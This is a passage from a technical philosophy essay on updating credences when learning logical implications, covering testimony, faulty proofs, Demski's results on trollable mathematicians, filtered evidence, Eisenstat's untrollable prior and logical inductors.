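| share with q true | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

In field 1, entailments are equally common in all three combinations of truth values that allow them, and deletion gives the right answer. In field 2, true and false theories entail their predictions equally often, and Jeffrey's first step gives the right answer. In field 3, true theories entail their predictions twice as often as false ones, and Garber's example fits this case. An agent who knows which kind of field she is in can work out her new credences even if she has never considered this particular implication. If she has no idea which kind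 it is, Dogramaci's permissive answer fairly describes her position.

The dispute is about whether there is a credence in "p ⊢ q" that the agent *ought* to have had, given her evidence about such cases. If there is, it doesn't matter that she never formed it, because she can work it out now and update from there. If there isn't, her old opinions settle the new ones only if she had already considered the implication. Logical inductors support the first answer up to a point, since in the long run their prices match frequencies that no efficient trader can improve on. But a single pair of p and q belongs to many sequences at once, such as theories in this field, derivations of this length, and predictions as specific as this one. The frequencies may differ between sequences, so the agent has to decide which to use.

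## Proving, being told, and being shown selected proofs

Suppose the agent has based her credence in "p ⊢ q" on similar cases or her own earlier opinions. How far a discovery should move that credence still depends on how she learns of it. She might derive q from p herself, hear from a colleague that somebody has done so, or read a series of theorems that someone selected for her. An updating rule that works for one of these sources may mislead her about another.

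### Being told

Under Garber's rule the agent had credence 0.2 in L, the sentence "p ⊢ q". Now a colleague tells her that p entails q. She thinks he would be 90 per cent likely to say this if it were true and 10 per cent likely if it were false. His remark is an event that she can conditionalize on:

P′(L) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69.

If the remark bears on p and q only through L, her credences conditional on L and on not-L stay fixed. They are 0.75 and 0.5625 for p, and 0.9 and 0.275 for q. Averaging them with the new weights gives 0.69 in p and 0.71 in q. A second colleague, equally reliable and working independently, would take her most of the way to the result of a proof:

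| | L | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| one colleague asserts L | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| a second, independent colleague asserts L | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| certain of L | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If the second colleague is only repeating the first, his remark should change nothing. If the first colleague would probably have mentioned a derivation had he known of one, his silence is also evidence, and it would lower her credence in L to about 0.03 and in p to 0.57.

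Garber's rule handles all of this easily because it gives her a credence that testimony can change. Garber treats conditionalization as sufficient but not necessary for changing credences rationally, so he needn't claim that every kind of logical learning works this way.

To apply Pettigrew's rule, the agent can first distinguish worlds by whether the colleague makes the remark, then delete those where he keeps quiet. Deleting every world where p does not entail q would be rash, because he is sometimes wrong, and deleting none would ignore him. If she gives the worlds the same weights, she gets Garber's figures. An agent who thinks L equally likely whether p is true or false, as Jeffrey's first step in effect assumes, would keep her credence of 0.6 in p and raise her credence in q to 0.62.

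The assumption that the remark bears on p and q only through L can fail. A devoted supporter of p might claim that p entails whatever the instrument has just recorded. His remark would then be evidence about the reading as well as about the logic.

An agent learns less when a perfectly reliable colleague tells her that p entails q than when she proves it herself. Suppose the proof derives a lemma r from p, and then q from r. If she works through it and ends with credences of 0.75 in p and 0.9 in q, her credence in r must lie between those figures. If she is only told that p entails q, she may keep a credence of 0.3 in r. If an experiment later refutes r, she will know that p is false only if she worked through the proof.

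### Proofs that turn out to contain a mistake

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. It had a gap, which he repaired in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. Anyone who followed the 1993 lectures had good reason to become very confident in the theorem, and then less confident on hearing of the gap.

Conditionalization cannot represent the second change if the first made the listener certain of X. If P(X) = 1, then P(X and E) = P(E) for every E, so P(X | E) = 1 whenever P(E) > 0. Pettigrew's rule cannot represent the second change either, because the rule does not restore deleted worlds.

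Pettigrew's suggestion that only reliable processes rule out worlds doesn't help. Following a leading expert's lectures is presumably reliable, and because the theorem is true, the worlds the listener was left with included the actual one. On this suggestion, he would therefore count as having ruled out the other worlds, and should have stayed certain when he heard of the gap.

One remedy is for the agent to remain less than certain of L and use Jeffrey conditionalization, as she did when she was only 90 per cent sure of her derivation. She can then lower her credence in L again if someone finds an error. But the rule takes her new credence in L as given, so it does not determine how much an error should lower it.

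She can calculate that if she conditionalizes on the statement "I seem to have a proof" instead of on L. Suppose she thinks that, if p entails q, she has a 45 per cent chance of finding a sound proof and a 5 per cent chance of being taken in by a faulty one. If p does not entail q, she has a 2 per cent chance of being taken in. An apparent proof is then 25 times as likely if L is true. If she later learns that the proof contains an error, only the 5 and the 2 per cent still count. Suppose finally that she repairs the error, and that she considers an apparent repair 100 times as likely if L is true:

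| what she has learned | L | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| she seems to have a proof | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| the proof contains an error | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| she seems to have repaired it | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Learning of the error does not return her credence to 0.2, because a faulty proof was still more likely if the implication held than if it didn't. With other estimates, she might end below 0.2. She has to be certain only of how things seem to her, which is much safer than being certain of a theorem, although Jeffrey doubted that people are fully certain even of that.

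The method gives a more disputable verdict when the proof was sound all along. In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz considers someone who evaluates some data correctly and then gets misleading evidence that he made a mistake. Suppose our agent's proof is sound, but a reviewer tells her that it has a gap. She expects him to report a gap in 60 per cent of faulty proofs and 5 per cent of sound ones. Conditionalizing on his report lowers her credence in L from 0.86 to 0.52. The report bears on whether she reasoned correctly, so she would be overconfident to ignore it, though a defender of logical omniscience would object that no reviewer's report can bear on a logical truth.

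Dogramaci's norms also permit her to lower her credence, even if she has never estimated how often she makes mistakes. This seems closer to how mathematicians respond. But the norms do not determine whether she should settle at 0.2, 0.38 or 0.8.

### Theorems chosen to mislead

A colleague may be wrong, and a proof may be faulty. Less obviously, someone can mislead an agent using only correct proofs of true theorems.

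Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a statement B. A prover shows her a proof of "if X₁ then B", where X₁ is a statement that she gives credence 0.5, independently of B. She deletes "X₁ and not-B". That removes half of her credence in not-B and none of her credence in B, so her odds on B double and her credence in it rises to 0.57. The prover then proves "if X₂ then B" and "if X₃ then B" for two more such statements, and her credence in B rises first to 0.73 and then to 0.84.

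But a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the prover can refute X₁, X₂ and X₃, he can prove all three conditionals without knowing anything about B, and B may well be false. He can also lower her credence in B by proving "if B then Y" for a theorem Y that she doubts, since she then deletes "B and not-Y". Learning "if p then q" by deletion always counts against p and in favour of q, so he can move her credence in B either way by choosing whether to put B first or second in the conditional.

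Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that an agent cannot avoid this by choosing her initial credences well. The simplest of his theorems, whose proof he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any computable assignment of credences to the sentences of Peano arithmetic that obeys the probability axioms for "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem credence 0. For any sentence x with credence strictly between 0 and 1, conditionalizing on some sequence of theorems drives the credence in x as high or as low as one likes.

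The proof relies on a known limit of computation. No program that always gives an answer can say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. It follows that there is a theorem t with

P(t | x) ≤ 1/2.

If there were no such t, every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 conditional on x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by calculating these credences.

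Since t is a theorem, so is "if x then t". When the agent conditionalizes on it, she keeps all her credence in not-x but only the part of her credence in x that is on "x and t", which is at most half. Her odds on x therefore fall by half or more. Proving "if not-x then t" instead at least doubles her odds on x. Her new credences still meet the conditions of the theorem, so the prover can repeat either step as often as he likes. Ten halvings would take her from 0.4 to below 0.001, and twenty doublings would then take her above 0.99.

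Garber's agent conditionalizes on "x ⊢ y" instead of on the bare conditional, but Demski's main theorem shows that a version of this strategy has a similar problem. The agent conditionalizes on statements of the form □t, meaning "t is provable", and her credences respect a logic of provability called GLS, in which whatever is provable is true. She again gives every theorem a credence above 0. If her credence in ◊x, meaning "x cannot be refuted", lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for some theorem t, learning □t at least halves her odds on ◊x. In the proof, t is always a conditional "if x then y", so she in effect learns that x implies y.

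By two corollaries, a prover can push her credence in x as low as he likes if her credence in ◊x is strictly between 0 and 1, and as high as he likes if her credence in □x is strictly between 0 and 1. A further theorem is that, given any sequence of such updates, he can insert extra theorems so that her credence in some sentence never converges. Garber requires only that implication sentences obey modus ponens, so his agent need not respect GLS. But adding implication sentences to her language does not by itself protect her from such a prover.

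Demski points out that the prover can also make the agent arbitrarily wrong about a sentence that someone will eventually settle, which may matter more than such swings in sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. The basic effect can occur without malice. Demski suggests, for example, that learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox may make someone doubt the axiom of choice. The paradox is a theorem, proved with that axiom, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

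### Asking who chose the proofs

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar problem outside logic. A clever arguer wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can say only true things but can leave out whatever he likes, and he points to a blue stamp on the box, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who knows how the arguer chooses what to say should ask how likely he was to have something favourable to point to even if the box were empty.

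The agent can treat the prover in the same way. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he is honest, checking conditionals that she named in advance, or that he is hunting for false Xs. If B is false, an honest prover would find all three conditionals true only one time in eight. A hunter would come back with three proofs whatever the truth about B. The table compares her credence in B under this approach with the results of updating on the conditionals alone:

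| proofs seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete "X and not-B" | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Jeffrey's first step: move "X and not-B" to "X and B" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| delete, but allow a 50 per cent chance that he hunts for false Xs | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Jeffrey's first step makes her easier to mislead than deletion does, because it gives all the displaced credence to B. If she allows that the prover may be biased, her credence in B cannot rise above 0.57 however many proofs she sees, because each one also makes her more suspicious of him. If she were sure that he looks for false Xs, her credence in B would stay at 0.4. Dogramaci's agent could also stay at 0.4. His norm requires only that her credence in X be no higher than her credence in B, so she may lower her credence in X without changing her credence in B.

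Demski reports a suggestion along these lines, that a person who sees coloured balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random. He adds that he has not found a good way to model this for proofs. This is difficult partly because the agent must consider which other theorems the prover could have proved in order to judge how likely he was to show her this one. That is itself a logical question, often harder than the question about B.

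An agent can apply the method more easily to her own work, where she knows how she chose what to prove. Demski is less worried about hostile provers than about mathematicians who mislead themselves in this way. Suppose the agent attempts eight conditionals of the form "if X then B", and has a 50% chance of proving each one that is true. She proves three and gives up on five. Each success doubles her odds on B, as before. If B is true, all the conditionals are true and she fails half the time. If B is false, she fails three-quarters of the time, so each failure multiplies her odds by 2/3. Her credence in B ends at 0.41, almost where it began, if she counts all eight attempts, but at 0.84 if she remembers only the three proofs.

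### A prior that a prover cannot push around

In January 2018 Demski published a solution by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The agent imagines that nature announces a sequence of sentences, drawing each at random, with a fixed positive weight μ(S) for every sentence S. If a draw contradicts the earlier announcements by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", nature discards it and draws again. The agent's credence in S is the probability that S appears somewhere in the sequence. When she sees a proof of t, she conditionalizes on the statement that t was the next sentence in the sequence, which is more specific than t itself.

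While S is unsettled, the chance that nature announces S next is at least μ(S), and the chance that it announces not-S next is at least μ(not-S), so her credence in S stays between μ(S) and 1 − μ(not-S), whatever theorems a prover shows her and in whatever order. Her credences also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences she eventually sees. If she eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a probability distribution over the consistent ways of settling every arithmetical sentence.

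A toy case shows how the rule weakens the prover's trick. Suppose that only B, not-B, X and not-X have appreciable weight, 1/4 each, so her credence in B starts at 1/2. She then sees a proof of "if X then B". If nature next announces B or X, B is true. If it announces not-B, B is false, and if it announces not-X, her credence in B is 1/2 again. Her credence in B after seeing the proof is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.625, where deletion would give 0.67. The difference grows with more Xs. If B and not-B have weight 0.1 each, and the Xs and their negations share the rest equally, her credence in B never passes 5/6, however many conditionals she sees. Under deletion, ten conditionals would take it above 0.999.

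Eisenstat's agent still conditionalizes. Demski's theorems don't apply to her because she conditionalizes on a proof's place in a sequence as well as on its content. In effect, she assumes that nature drew the proofs at random, and she never revises this assumption. After a thousand conditionals that all favour B, she still expects the next sentence to be a random draw, whereas a person would have become suspicious long before then.

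Her protection is also uneven. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For most sentences, the two bounds are so close to 0 and 1 that a prover can move her credence nearly as far as before. A follow-up post, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to extend the idea with randomly chosen programs that list sentences. An earlier prior of this kind used such programs to give positive probability to certain infinite lists of sentences at once.

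A logical inductor is protected in a different way, because its prices converge for any deductive process. A prover who watches the prices and picks each theorem to push them the wrong way counts as a deductive process if a program could carry out his strategy, so he cannot drive the price of B up and down forever. Demski's theorems don't apply, because the inductor does not update by conditionalizing its old prices on each theorem.

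Demski thought that an agent who changes her mathematical opinions without conditionalizing will want to change how she updates, because she would not have endorsed the result beforehand. He therefore thought that resisting misleading proofs conflicts with endorsing one's own future opinions. Eisenstat's prior eases the conflict, since his agent does conditionalize. An inductor's expected later prices match its current ones, but only in the long run. Convergence also doesn't keep misleading proofs from distorting its prices on any particular day. After three proofs of the form "if X then B", an inductor may price B at 0.84, or even at 0.99.
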